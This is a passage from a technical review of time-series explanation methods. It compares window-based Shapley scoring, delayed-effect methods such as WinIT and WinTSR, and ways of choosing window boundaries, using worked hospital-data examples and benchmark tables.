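TSHAP's scores also don't have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. In this example, each of the ten windows gets 1/2 in its own two-player calculation, so the scores total 5, but the output changes by only 1. Each score is a correct Shapley value, but for a different game. Neither these scores nor those from Sliding WindowSHAP should be read as percentages of a prediction.

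If a model adds up separate contributions from different hours, a window's total score does not depend on how the hours are divided into windows. Comparing the score under two divisions therefore helps test whether the model combines information across windows. If heart rate over hours 37 to 48 scores 0.10 whether or not the earlier hours are merged, that score is probably safe to report. If the score changes from 0.10 to 0.25, much of the effect depends on combinations of windows, and a single number summarizes it poorly.

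Nayebi and colleagues turn window scores back into timestep scores by dividing each score by the window's length. This keeps the total correct but gives equal credit to every hour, even if one reading caused the whole effect. Window length alone can also change how a chart looks, since a score of 0.24 becomes 0.01 per hour in a 24-hour window and 0.06 per hour in a four-hour window. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) also normalizes scores by length, in a comparison of eight ways of dividing a series.

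### When opposite scores cancel

Nayebi and colleagues give another reason to prefer windows. Neighboring timesteps sometimes have scores of nearly equal size and opposite sign. These scores cancel when the timesteps are grouped into a single window, which they describe as demonstrating the window's "true insignificance".

To see why this doesn't follow, suppose a simple model outputs a late heart rate reading minus an early one, and the baseline for both is 80.

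| Patient's readings, early and late | Score of early reading | Score of late reading | Score of both as one window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 90 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| 90 and 95 | −10 | +15 | +5 |
| 85 and 90 | −5 | +10 | +5 |

For the first patient, the window scores zero, which means that the two readings together gave the same output as the baseline. The model still depends on both readings, and a change of five beats in either one would change the output by five. A steady heart rate may be why the model predicts that a patient is safe.

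The score of zero also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a patient whose heart rate rose from 70 to 90, the model outputs 20 for that patient, and the same steady readings score −20, which looks like strong evidence of low risk.

The claim does hold for sampling noise. KernelSHAP's estimates for thousands of timesteps contain random errors, and opposite errors in neighboring timesteps should cancel. Opposite scores can also come from a model that compares two readings. One can tell which is the cause by splitting the window and recalculating the scores with more samples, because only the opposite scores caused by noise will shrink.

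Cancellation can also interfere with the search for windows. Dynamic WindowSHAP begins with the whole sequence, so for the first patient it would find a score of zero and stop without scoring the two readings separately. TimeSHAP could merge two old events that both matter but have opposite effects. TIME's swap and order tests are less prone to this problem because they measure error over many patients, most of whom don't have two identical readings. For a single patient, reporting the score of each half of a window next to its total would reveal many such cases.

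### What replaces an absent window

Every score in this section depends on the values that replace an absent window. Many studies use zeros, assuming that zero carries no information. Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested this assumption by training ROCKET, a widely used classifier, on 49 two-class data sets and giving each trained classifier a series of zeros. In 42 cases, the classifier gave one class a probability above 95%. An explanation that uses zeros as its baseline would then describe how the real series differs from one that the model already assigns to a class with high probability.

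They propose choosing a baseline whose output is close to the value the user wants to compare the prediction with. For a two-class model, they suggest a probability of 0.5, where the predicted class changes. The table shows how well TSHAP's scores matched the expected ones for the sine-wave model with different baselines. A match of 1 means the scores have the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated.

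| Baseline | Average probability of its predicted class | Match with expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.00 | −0.174 |
| Average of the training series | 0.99 | 0.708 |
| Average of the two class averages | 1.00 | 0.646 |
| All training series, with scores averaged | 0.62 | 0.906 |
| A series made to lie near the decision boundary | 0.54 | 0.911 |

The baseline has to fit the question being asked, so the low match for zeros doesn't mean that a zero baseline is always wrong. Le Nguyen and Ifrim defined the expected scores relative to the decision boundary, so a baseline at that boundary was bound to do well. When they had the model predict the total frequency and used zero as the point of comparison, the same all-zero series reached a match of 0.922.

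Their test on the UCR data is open to the same objection, because it replaces important timesteps with zeros. This may partly explain why random scores achieved 0.154 on the Wine data, compared with 0.059 for TSHAP's averaged windows.

For the hospital model, a baseline with an output of 0.5 seems a poor choice. Most patients survived, so the explanation would usually list reasons why a patient's risk is below 50%. A doctor would probably rather know why a patient's risk differs from a typical patient's.

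A typical patient is still hard to construct. TimeSHAP replaces absent events with each feature's average over the training data. In the hospital data, this would put fractions such as 0.3 in columns that can only be 0 or 1, and a removed window of heart rate would become a flat line with a possible jump at each end. Using many real patients as baselines and averaging the scores avoids the fractions but takes longer, about 100 times as long as a single baseline with the sine waves. Real baselines also create the same unrealistic combinations of measurements as window swaps.

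### Grouping measurements as well as hours

A window of one variable can be too narrow a unit if the model responds to several variables at once, such as falling blood pressure together with a rising heart rate. As in the product example, separate players then have to share the credit for a joint effect. TimeSHAP handles both time and features by first finding the important events and the important features. It then scores each combination of the two separately and merges everything else into a few large groups. With 60 events and 10 features, of which two events and three features matter, this leaves 13 players instead of 600.

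*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) derives the groups from the data. It measures how strongly the features in each pair depend on each other, including nonlinear dependence, and clusters the features by these measurements. For each cluster, it then cuts the sequence where it detects a change in the distribution of values. A player is one cluster over one of its windows, and different clusters can have different windows.

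In a model of daily stock returns, for instance, one player consisted of two moving averages of the S&P 500 index over the latest seven trading days. This player lowered the predicted return by 0.009 before a fall of 3.63% in April 2022.

Kim and Park compared six methods by replacing the highest-scoring values with averages, a few at a time, and measuring the rise in the model's error. The figures below summarize this rise, and higher is better. SequenceSHAP, which the other studies in this section didn't test, uses windows of varying length that cover all features.

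| Method | Phone motion sensors | Electricity transformer | Heart recordings | S&P 500 (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.523 | 10.344 | 0.066 | 1.18 |
| TimeSHAP | 2.294 | 14.867 | 0.098 | 2.41 |
| WindowSHAP | 1.912 | 17.344 | 0.087 | 1.62 |
| TSHAP | 3.089 | 24.411 | 0.087 | 3.24 |
| SequenceSHAP | 3.453 | 22.208 | 0.132 | 3.70 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | 3.955 | 26.524 | 0.171 | 5.94 |

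GroupSegment-SHAP came first on all four data sets, and each lead over the runner-up was statistically significant. KernelSHAP, which scores every value separately, came last each time. Part of the gap between them may come from KernelSHAP using fewer model runs. In the timing tests on the transformer data, KernelSHAP took 0.026 seconds at the largest setting and GroupSegment-SHAP took 0.473. At that setting, GroupSegment-SHAP samples 50 orders of about 24 players, which takes roughly 1,200 model runs. KernelSHAP seems to have used far fewer, judging by its time. If the main comparison used similar settings, KernelSHAP had to estimate 896 scores from very few runs.

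A further experiment on the transformer data separates the effects of grouping features and choosing windows.

| Features | Windows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped | Cut where the data change | 25.86 |
| Grouped | Equal length | 23.25 |
| Separate | Equal length | 20.79 |
| Separate | Cut where the data change | 18.15 |

Grouping the features helped with both kinds of window. Placing window boundaries where the data change helped when the features were grouped but made the result worse when they were separate. On this data set, combining related measurements mattered more than finding better time boundaries.

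Kim and Park also built synthetic data in which they knew the relevant region. The overlap between the region found and the true one averaged 0.403 for GroupSegment-SHAP, 0.324 for SequenceSHAP and about 0.08 for the others. They point out that the test may favor their method, because the true regions were groups of features over a window.

GroupSegment-SHAP still replaces absent players with averages. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with values that a statistical model generates to resemble real data and connect smoothly to the rest of the signal. For a heartbeat, the players are the regions that cardiologists already name, such as the QRS complex, the sharp spike when the main chambers contract.

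GRAIL describes each region by a few features, such as its height and trend, and scores them with Owen values. These are Shapley values restricted to orders in which each region's features join consecutively. The scores of a region's features then add up to the score the region would get as a single unit. In the product example, the first two inputs would each receive 1/4, for a total of 1/2, the same as their window. This solves the inconsistency between a window and its parts, though the total still depends on the choice of regions.

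Menadjiev and colleagues compared GRAIL with 12 other methods on 20 to 100 examples from each of six data sets. They measured how closely the ranking of the parts' scores matched the ranking of the model's responses to removing each part, with 1 as a perfect match. They did this twice, replacing the removed parts first with generated replacements and then with simpler ones that don't have to look realistic.

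| Data | Generated: GRAIL | Generated: best other method | Simple: GRAIL | Simple: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Synthetic signals with fixed attributes | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| Heartbeats, two databases | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| Heartbeats with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| FordA industrial sensors | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
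| Wafer industrial sensors | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 |

GRAIL led on every data set when the test used generated replacements, but on none when it used simple ones. Each method tends to do well when the test removes information the same way the method does. Menadjiev and colleagues warn about this effect, so they report both results. They also write that GRAIL still wins on real data with the simpler replacements, but the figures don't support this. On the first set of heartbeats, Dynamic WindowSHAP scored 0.517 and GRAIL 0.374.

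Generated replacements are more realistic in principle, but that depends on the generator. Menadjiev and colleagues found that their generator's uncertainty estimates were inaccurate on the data sets where GRAIL's scores looked most faithful.

GRAIL's result depended heavily on the named regions. When GRAIL had to find the regions itself, its score on the first set of heartbeats fell from 0.828 to 0.496, below KernelSHAP's 0.662. Hospital records rarely have an agreed equivalent of the QRS complex, so the lower score may better indicate how GRAIL would perform on them.

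Menadjiev and colleagues also tested GroupSegment-SHAP, using their own implementation. It scored 0.168 on the heartbeats with age and sex, while Dynamic WindowSHAP scored 0.463. Kim and Park found the opposite order on their heart recordings. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the heartbeat signal came from a single electrode lead, which left GroupSegment-SHAP no features to group.

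GRAIL can also treat facts that don't change over time as players. In a model that detects a thickened heart muscle, the patient's age had an average absolute score of 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex, and age ranked first in 62.5% of 40 cases. Adding age and sex as players reduced the share of cases in which the medically expected region ranked first from 57.5% to 32.5%. Scoring only windows would have hidden how much this model relied on age, and the same could happen with any hospital model that takes a patient's age as input along with hourly measurements.

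## Measuring effects that appear some time after the cause

Some models make a new prediction every hour instead of a single one at the end of the stay. In such a model, a reading at hour 5 may leave the prediction at hour 5 unchanged but raise the predicted risk at hour 7. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2023) introduced WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), which looks for such delays by measuring each reading's effect on a window of later predictions. This window covers the model's outputs, not its inputs, and WinIT still gives one score for each feature at each timestep instead of a window-level explanation like TIME's.

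### Why a same-hour comparison misses the delay

WinIT builds on FIT (Feature Importance in Time), the method of Tonekaboni and colleagues. FIT asks how much of the latest change in the prediction a new reading can explain by itself:

$$\text{FIT}(j,t)=\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1})-\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t,j}).$$

Here $p_t$ is the prediction at timestep $t$, $p_{t-1}$ is the one before it, and $p_{t,j}$ is the prediction when the model receives feature $j$'s new reading but plausible substitutes for the other features' new readings. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

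Suppose a model reads three features, and a spike in the first one at hour 5 changes the predicted label at hour 7. At hour 5 the prediction doesn't change, so both terms are zero and the spike scores zero. At hour 7 the prediction changes. Because the spike is already in the model's input, any one of the three new readings is enough for the model to give the new label. The second term is therefore zero for every feature, and all three readings at hour 7 get full credit for a change caused by the spike.

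Comparing one timestep at a time can also make the scores erratic. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) found that FIT's scores changed abruptly on intensive care data in five-minute steps, even though the patients' measurements followed smooth trends, and suggested the one-step comparison as a cause.

### Removing a stretch twice and subtracting

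To score feature $j$ at timestep $a$, WinIT removes the feature from $a$ to a later timestep $b$ and records the change in the prediction at $b$, written $i(a,b)$. It then does the same from $a+1$ to $b$ and subtracts:

$$I(a,b)=i(a,b)-i(a+1,b).$$

When $b=a$, the score is $i(a,a)$ because there is nothing to subtract. The change is the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all labels. For the spike at hour 5, the calculation for the prediction at hour 7 is as follows.

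| Reading | Change after removing it and the later readings | Change after removing only the later readings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hour 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Hour 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One label's probability falls from 1 to 0 and the other's rises from 0 to 1, so the change is 2, and only the spike is given credit for it.

WinIT then averages these scores over $N$ predictions, starting with the one at $a$. With $N=2$, the average covers hours 5 and 6, and the spike scores zero. With $N=3$ it scores 2/3, and with $N=10$ it scores 1.6 if the label stays changed. The average doesn't show how long the delay was, since an immediate effect that lasted eight hours would also score 1.6. Finding the delay requires looking at the separate values of $I(a,b)$.

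The method suits models that predict repeatedly. The hospital model in the running example predicts only after hour 48, so with $N=10$ only readings from hours 39 to 48 could receive a score. One could run the network after every hour, but it was trained to predict from complete 48-hour records.

### What the generator fills in

WinIT replaces removed readings with values from a second network, the generator, which predicts each feature up to $N$ steps ahead from the patient's earlier record. Leung and colleagues used a small GRU that outputs a mean and a spread for each future value, and averaged the model's predictions over three random draws. The generator uses all features up to time $a-1$ but nothing later, so its values can conflict with the patient's other measurements, just as values from swapped windows can.

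*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) points out that the standard versions of FIT and WinIT also assume dense, regularly sampled data. This makes them awkward to use on raw hospital records.

The generator also affects what the score means. Suppose a patient's pH is 7.4 until a measurement at hour 5 gives 7.2, the data carry that value forward, and the model uses only the latest value. If WinIT removes hours 5 to 7, the generator fills in about 7.4 and the prediction changes. If it removes only hours 6 and 7, the generator still has the 7.2 from hour 5 as input and fills in about 7.2, so the prediction stays the same. WinIT therefore attributes the prediction at hour 7 entirely to hour 5, even though the model uses only the copied value at hour 7. The score identifies when the information arrived, which a doctor may well prefer, rather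 than which timestep the model uses.

A single bad reading can receive a negative average score. Suppose the heart rate is 80, jumps to 120 at hour 5 and returns to 80, and the generator repeats the last value it saw. Removing hours 5 and 6 leaves the prediction at hour 6 unchanged, because the generator fills in 80. Removing only hour 6 makes the generator fill in 120, which changes the prediction by some amount $d$. The jump scores $d$ for the prediction at hour 5 but $-d$ for those at hour 6 and every later hour in the window, so its average over three predictions is $-d/3$. A better generator would predict the heart rate's return to 80, which would reduce the problem.

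*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tested WinIT on forecasting models with two inputs, the second of which partly repeats the first. WinIT and FIT both gave the first input a score of zero whether or not the model used it. Dynamask, described below, gave it 0 when the model ignored it and 0.01 when the model used it. The paper counts WinIT's zero for the ignored input as a success, although a method that always returned zero would also pass that test.

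The zeros are also surprising given WinIT's formula. If the first input and the noise in the second have variance 1, all coefficients are 1, and the generator is accurate, the first input should score about 0.33 when the model doesn't use it and 0.99 when it does. The zeros may therefore come from how the test adapted WinIT to forecasting. Still, a score of 0.33 for an unused input would be a weakness for anyone who wants to know only which inputs the model uses directly.

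### Delayed spikes and changing states

Leung and colleagues first tested WinIT on artificial data with known answers. In the first two data sets, each example has three random series of 80 timesteps. The label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in the first series, or two steps later in the delayed version. In the third, State, a hidden state determines which feature controls the label, and the correct answer is that feature at each moment when the state changes.

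One of the comparison methods, Dynamask, comes from Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*. It learns a mask with a number $m$ between 0 and 1 for every reading $x$, and replaces the reading with

$$m\,x+(1-m)\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is an average of the same feature at nearby timesteps. (A version with a blur instead of an average also exists.) Training adjusts the mask to keep the model's prediction as close as possible to the original while pushing a chosen fraction of the numbers toward 1 and the rest toward 0. An optional penalty discourages sudden changes in the mask over time. Readings with numbers near 1 are the ones the prediction needs.

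The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the correct readings outrank all others. The last column instead uses average precision, a stricter calculation that gives less credit for tied scores. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are general methods based on how the output responds to changes in the input.

| Method | Spike | Delayed spike | State | State, average precision |
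|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 | 0.038 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 | 0.194 |

The delay barely affected WinIT, but it caused FIT to rank the correct reading 168th out of 240 on average, worse than a random ordering would. A method doesn't need a window of predictions to handle a delay, however, since DeepLIFT, which doesn't use one, did nearly as well with the delay as without it.

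Dynamask's scores are almost all near 0 or 1, so many of them tie, which makes its figures harder to interpret. If the correct reading ties for first place with about 200 others, the usual calculation gives just over 0.5. Dynamask's 0.502 may therefore mean that it barely singled out the spike. Ties also explain its narrow lead over WinIT on State, which disappears when average precision is used instead.

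The State results also depend on how the right answer is defined. Crabbé and van der Schaar objected that one feature controls the label at every timestep, not only when the state changes. In their version of the test, which counts the controlling feature at every timestep, Dynamask scored 0.85, Integrated Gradients 0.79 and every other method at most 0.70. The comparison predates WinIT. Their definition seems better for finding what the model uses, and the original one for finding what made the prediction change.

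### Results on hospital data and the choice of window

On MIMIC-III, Leung and colleagues explained a GRU that predicts death from 28 measurements over 48 hours with an AUC of 0.81. They replaced each patient's 50 highest-scoring readings and measured how much the AUC fell.

| Method | Fall in AUC | Average change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 0.099 | 0.079 |
| Dynamask | 0.082 | 0.076 |
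| FIT | 0.073 | 0.070 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.020 | 0.027 |

WinIT clearly leads Dynamask for the AUC, but its lead for the predictions themselves is less than the standard deviation of either result across training runs. When the test instead replaced the top 5% of readings in the whole test set, WinIT led by more, with a fall of 0.098 against 0.068.

These results used a window of ten predictions. On the delayed spikes, performance rose with the window size $N$ until $N=3$, the smallest window that contains the delay, and then leveled off. On MIMIC-III it also rose, then stayed about the same over a wide range of sizes. Computing time grows in proportion to $N$, so trying several values is practical. Averaging over the window worked better than taking the largest single effect. In a version of the test that replaced fewer readings, AUC fell by 0.076 with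 averaging and by 0.063 with the largest effect.

With 28 measurements and 48 hours, WinIT still outputs 1,344 numbers per patient. Leung and colleagues list this kind of output among the method's possible limitations. They would like methods that identify "important higher-level patterns or trends over a series of observations", which they believe would make explanations easier to interpret. Their reasoning is similar to the argument for scoring windows of input.

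### Three ways to hide a reading

Replacing one reading removes little information if the next reading is almost the same, so Leung and colleagues compared three ways of replacing a reading together with those that follow it.

- **END** repeats the value from just before the flagged reading until the end of the record. If heart rate at hour 5 is flagged, this replaces 44 values, but if hour 45 is flagged, it replaces only four.
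- **STD** does the same but stops once the original heart rate has moved more than one standard deviation from its value at the flagged hour.
- **STD-BAL** uses the same stopping rule and works down the list of flagged readings until it has replaced a fixed number of values, so each explanation method gets about the same amount of damage.

END favors methods that flag early readings, because flagging an earlier reading leads to more replacements. Integrated Gradients and the other gradient methods mostly flag recent hours, probably because a recurrent network's gradients fade over time. These methods ranked differently against FIT and two simpler removal methods when the test used STD or STD-BAL instead of END.

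WinIT came first with all three strategies, and also when the model was an LSTM or a convolutional network. However, all three strategies replace a run of readings starting at the flagged one, much as WinIT does when it calculates its scores, so the test may favor WinIT.

Later comparisons were less favorable to WinIT. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), it scored lower than Integrated Gradients on two artificial data sets (0.507 versus 0.752 and 0.457 versus 0.576) and on heart recordings (0.305 versus 0.418). Each series in these tasks has one label, so WinIT's main advantage, the window of later predictions, helps little.

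The test may also partly explain why Integrated Gradients did poorly on MIMIC-III. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) showed that removing readings all at once lets opposite effects cancel out. When they removed readings one by one and added up the changes, Integrated Gradients scored 0.342 on MIMIC-III, while three newer methods scored 0.204 or less.

### WinTSR: weighting each reading by its hour

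*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025; first posted in 2024) extended the study of delayed effects to forecasting. For every step of the forecast, it scores every reading in the window, which is the stretch of past values given to the model. It first replaces all features at one timestep with random values and scores that timestep by how much the output changes. It then replaces each reading separately and multiplies the resulting change in the output by the timestep's score. The method does not require training a generator.

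Suppose replacing heart rate changes the output by 0.1 at both hour 20 and hour 40, but the scores for the two hours are 0.2 and 0.8. Heart rate then gets 0.02 at hour 20 and 0.08 at hour 40, and the difference may come entirely from glucose or another feature that matters at hour 40. WinTSR also never removes neighboring timesteps together, so a reading with carried-forward copies on both sides can still score close to zero.

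Islam and Fox compared 11 methods on five recent models, including a transformer and a forecaster built on a language model. Two data sets recorded hourly electricity use and road traffic, and the models used 96 hours of input to forecast the next 24. The third covered 22,988 MIMIC-III patients. One test replaced the highest-scoring 5% to 15% of readings and measured how much worse the predictions became. The table shows averages over the five models. Higher is better, and the scales differ between data sets.

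| Method | Electricity | Traffic | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinTSR | 12.6 | 12.0 | 0.582 |
| Replacing one reading at a time | 11.0 | 11.1 | 0.580 |
| WinIT | 9.6 | 7.7 | 0.528 |

A second test kept only the top readings. With its results included, WinTSR had the best average rank on all three data sets, while WinIT came fifth, eighth and sixth, and Dynamask came last each time. But on the hospital data, weighting by the hour added almost nothing to replacing one reading at a time. The test also replaces individual readings but not the values that follow them, which suits WinTSR better than WinIT.

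In the electricity and traffic examples that Islam and Fox plotted, the most important inputs were the latest hour and the same hour on the previous day. For one MIMIC-III patient, WinTSR found important readings in both the first and last 12 hours, while WinIT found them only in the last 12. WinIT's limited window may explain this difference, since the model makes just one prediction per patient.

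### TempShap: separating the input time from the forecast time

WinIT averages over later predictions, but *TempShap* scores each past reading separately for each step of a forecast. The scores are based on prediction error, so they require the true outcome and can't explain a forecast at the time the model makes it. Averaging the sizes of a feature's scores over the forecast steps shows when in the input the feature matters, and averaging them over the past readings shows how its influence changes over the forecast.

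TempShap uses averages from the training data as its baseline input and estimates the Shapley values from random orders, each paired with its reverse. One such pair gives the exact values for a linear forecaster, but other models need more pairs.

In an artificial test with 24 timesteps and eight features, only timesteps 8 to 11 of one feature and 16 to 19 of another affected the target. These stretches are centered at 9.5 and 17.5, and TempShap's profiles were centered at 9.7 and 17.0. In another test, a feature's influence shrank by 15% with each step of the forecast, and the second profile followed this decline.

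The profiles were less distinct on real data. For climate measurements, electricity transformers and exchange rates, with three models each, most input profiles were nearly flat. Their centers ranged from 11.4 to 14.3 on a scale from 0 to 23, where a flat profile has a center of 11.5. A model that relies on both the oldest and the newest values could also have a center near the middle, so the center alone isn't enough to identify a flat profile. The main feature's influence often fluctuated over the forecast instead of steadily fading.

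Shapley scores also help when two inputs carry the same information. For two features with a correlation of 0.98, removing one feature at a time gave the pair 50% of its joint value, while TempShap gave it 104%. The result on real data depended on how the test replaced removed readings. With averages as replacements, TempShap's ranking beat the one-at-a-time ranking in 26 of 27 runs. With values predicted from the remaining readings, it did so in only 11.

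## Choosing where one window ends and the next begins

A method that scores whole windows needs boundaries, and moving a boundary by a few hours can change which measurement looks most important. The simplest approach is to make all windows the same length. Other methods place boundaries where the data change, or choose them based on how the model being explained behaves.

### A boundary in the wrong place

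Suppose a patient's heart rate is 80 except from hour 23 to hour 26, when it is 120. This spell raises the predicted risk of death by 0.20, and a rise in glucose that fits inside one window adds 0.15. With eight-hour windows, a boundary after hour 24 cuts the heart rate spell in half. Each half gets a Shapley value of 0.10, so glucose appears to matter most. Moving the heart rate boundaries four hours later puts the whole spell in the window from hour 21 to hour 28. That window gets a value of 0.20, so heart rate now ranks above glucose.

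Removing one window at a time can mislead even more, because the result depends on how the model responds to half a spell.

| How the model adds 0.20 | Fall in risk when either half is removed | Shapley value of each half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for each high hour | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All at once, after at least three high hours | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| All at once, after at least two high hours | 0 | 0.10 |

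In the last row, both halves look irrelevant because either one is enough. Dynamic WindowSHAP makes its first cut at the middle of the record, so it would split this spell too, and its later cuts can't rejoin the halves.

A window that is too wide causes a different problem. A window covering hours 13 to 36 gets the full 0.20, but 20 of its 24 hours are irrelevant, and a doctor might conclude that the patient had a day-long problem. Its score per hour is only 0.008, compared with 0.025 for the eight-hour window that contains the spell and 0.019 for an eight-hour glucose window, so heart rate falls behind glucose again when windows are ranked by score per hour.

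### Equal lengths

One can make equal windows by dividing the sequence length by the number of windows and spreading any leftover timesteps among them. For example, splitting 48 hours into five windows gives three of ten hours and two of nine. This takes almost no computation and needs no assumptions about the data, but the user has to choose the number of windows.

In *timeXplain*, Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020) suggest using as many windows as possible while keeping scores reasonably stable across repeated calculations. If there are too few windows, important and unimportant timesteps share a score, and if there are too many, the sampling behind KernelSHAP becomes unreliable. In their experiments, they used one window for every five timesteps, up to 30 windows, which would give nine for a 48-hour record.

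### Change points in the data

A change point is a moment when the statistical behavior of a sequence changes. ClaSP, which Ermshaus, Schäfer and Leser (2023), in *ClaSP*, describe in detail, finds such points by checking how easily one can tell the two sides of a possible boundary apart:

1. Cut the sequence into short overlapping snippets and find the few other snippets most similar in shape to each one.
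2. For a possible boundary, label every snippet "left" or "right".
3. Predict each snippet's label from the majority label of its most similar snippets, and score the predictions.
4. Repeat for every possible boundary and keep the one with the best score, if a significance test supports it.
5. Search each side in the same way until no new boundary passes the test.

Suppose there are eight snippets, where the first four are similar to one another and so are the last four, and each snippet's side of the boundary is predicted from three similar snippets. With a boundary after the fourth snippet, all eight predictions are correct. With a boundary after the third, seven are correct, because the fourth snippet is labeled "right" but its three matches are all on the left. With a boundary after the second, only four are correct. The real method uses a score that corrects for unequal numbers of snippets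 on the two sides, since plain accuracy would favor boundaries near the ends.

ClaSP gave the best segmentation on 70 of 107 test sequences. However, Ermshaus and colleagues consider only sequences that roughly repeat a pattern, such as a heartbeat or a walking rhythm, and hourly hospital readings mostly don't repeat one.

NNSegment also compares snippets. It is part of LIMESegment, an adaptation of LIME to time series (Sivill and Flach, 2022). LIME switches parts of the input on and off at random, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses its coefficients as scores. According to lecture slides from the University of Würzburg, NNSegment links each snippet to the one it correlates with most strongly and groups neighbors that are linked. It then merges groups with similar ratios of mean to standard deviation until it reaches the number of windows the user has set. Correlation is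 undefined for a constant snippet, which is awkward for hospital data with values carried forward.

Some methods replace the number of windows with a penalty for each boundary. Skandali (2026), in *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification*, uses one called PELT, which chooses the $m$ boundaries that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C(\text{window } i)+\beta m .$$

Here $C$ measures how much the values vary within a window and $\beta$ is the penalty. Suppose the heart rates are 80, 80, 80, 120, 120 and 120, and $C$ is the sum of squared distances from the window's mean. With a single window, $C$ is 2,400. A boundary in the middle reduces the total to zero but adds $\beta$, so PELT places one there if $\beta$ is below 2,400. It adds no second boundary, because there is no variation left to remove. The user no longer sets the number of windows directly, but the penalty still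 determines it.

All these methods find where the data change, but the model's use of the data may change at other points. If a model averages heart rate over hours 25 to 48 and a patient's heart rate is constant, no change-point method will put a boundary at hour 25.

### Letting the model choose

TIME sets its boundaries by the model's error over many patients. For a single prediction, Tran, Zhang and colleagues, in *InteDisUX* (2025), start with many short, equal windows and merge neighbors. They score each timestep $t$ with Integrated Gradients:

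$$\text{IG}_t(x)=(x_t-x'_t)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_t}\,d\alpha .$$

$F$ is the model's output, $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline input. The integral averages the output's sensitivity to that timestep as the whole input moves from the baseline to its real values. A window's score is the sum of its timesteps' scores, so when two windows are merged, the new window's score is the sum of theirs.

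At each step, the algorithm tries merging every pair of neighboring windows and calculates two gains:

- **Discrimination gain** is the rise in the average distance between neighboring windows. If four windows have distances of 1, 5 and 4 between neighbors, the average is 3.3. Merging the first two removes the distance of 1 and raises the average to 4.5, if the other distances stay the same.
- **Faithfulness gain** is the rise in the effect of reversing the highest-scoring window. Suppose reversing it lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.20 before a merge and by 0.30 after it. The gain is 0.10.

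The algorithm makes the merge with the highest discrimination gain, provided neither gain is negative, and stops when no merge qualifies. Merging can repair a bad cut, such as the one through the middle of the heart rate spell. But the faithfulness gain uses the correct class, which nobody knows yet for a patient still in intensive care, so the predicted class would have to replace it.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on 12 data sets from the UCR archive with five kinds of neural network: a convolutional network, a transformer, a fully connected network and two hybrids. The table averages their results over the 12 data sets. Faithfulness is how much the correct class's probability falls after reversing the top window, and robustness is how stable the explanation is after adding noise to the input.

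| Method | Boundaries | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| InteDisUX | Merged using the model | 0.463 | 0.764 |
| LIMESegment | Change points (NNSegment) | 0.205 | 0.743 |
| LIME, Neves and colleagues' version | Equal lengths | 0.110 | 0.274 |
| LIME, Guillemé and colleagues' version | Equal lengths | 0.086 | 0.205 |

InteDisUX had the highest faithfulness on all 12 data sets and was more robust than LIMESegment on eight. Its largest lead in faithfulness over LIMESegment was 0.487, on heart recordings. But the results varied a lot, with a spread about as large as the average on three data sets.

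The user still has to choose how many windows to start with. On one data set, a larger starting number raised faithfulness up to a maximum, while robustness usually fell.

*TimeSeg* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to pick, for each prediction, the windows that together carry the most information about the model's output.

### Eight ways of dividing a sequence, compared

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, by Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (September 2025), reports much less favorable results for elaborate boundaries. It compares equal-length windows with seven other methods: ClaSP, NNSegment, binary segmentation, bottom-up merging, kernel change-point detection, information gain and greedy Gaussian segmentation. None of them uses the model being explained. The explanations were sampled Shapley values for four classifiers: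 a residual neural network (ResNet), a random forest, and two fast time-series methods, MiniRocket and QUANT.

| Data | Timesteps | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint, hand movements | 150 | 1 | 2 |
| UWAVE, hand gestures | 315 | 3 | 8 |
| EOG, eye movements | 1,250 | 2 | 12 |
| Kepler, brightness of stars | 4,767 | 1 | 7 |
| Military press, a strength exercise | 161 | 8 | 4 |

The study used two tests of explanation quality. InterpretTime replaces a growing share of the timesteps, starting with those with the highest positive scores, and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. It does this with several kinds of replacement, such as random noise or the average value. AUCSE summarizes how well an explanation finds the important timesteps, and the F-score also accounts for how well it finds the unimportant ones.

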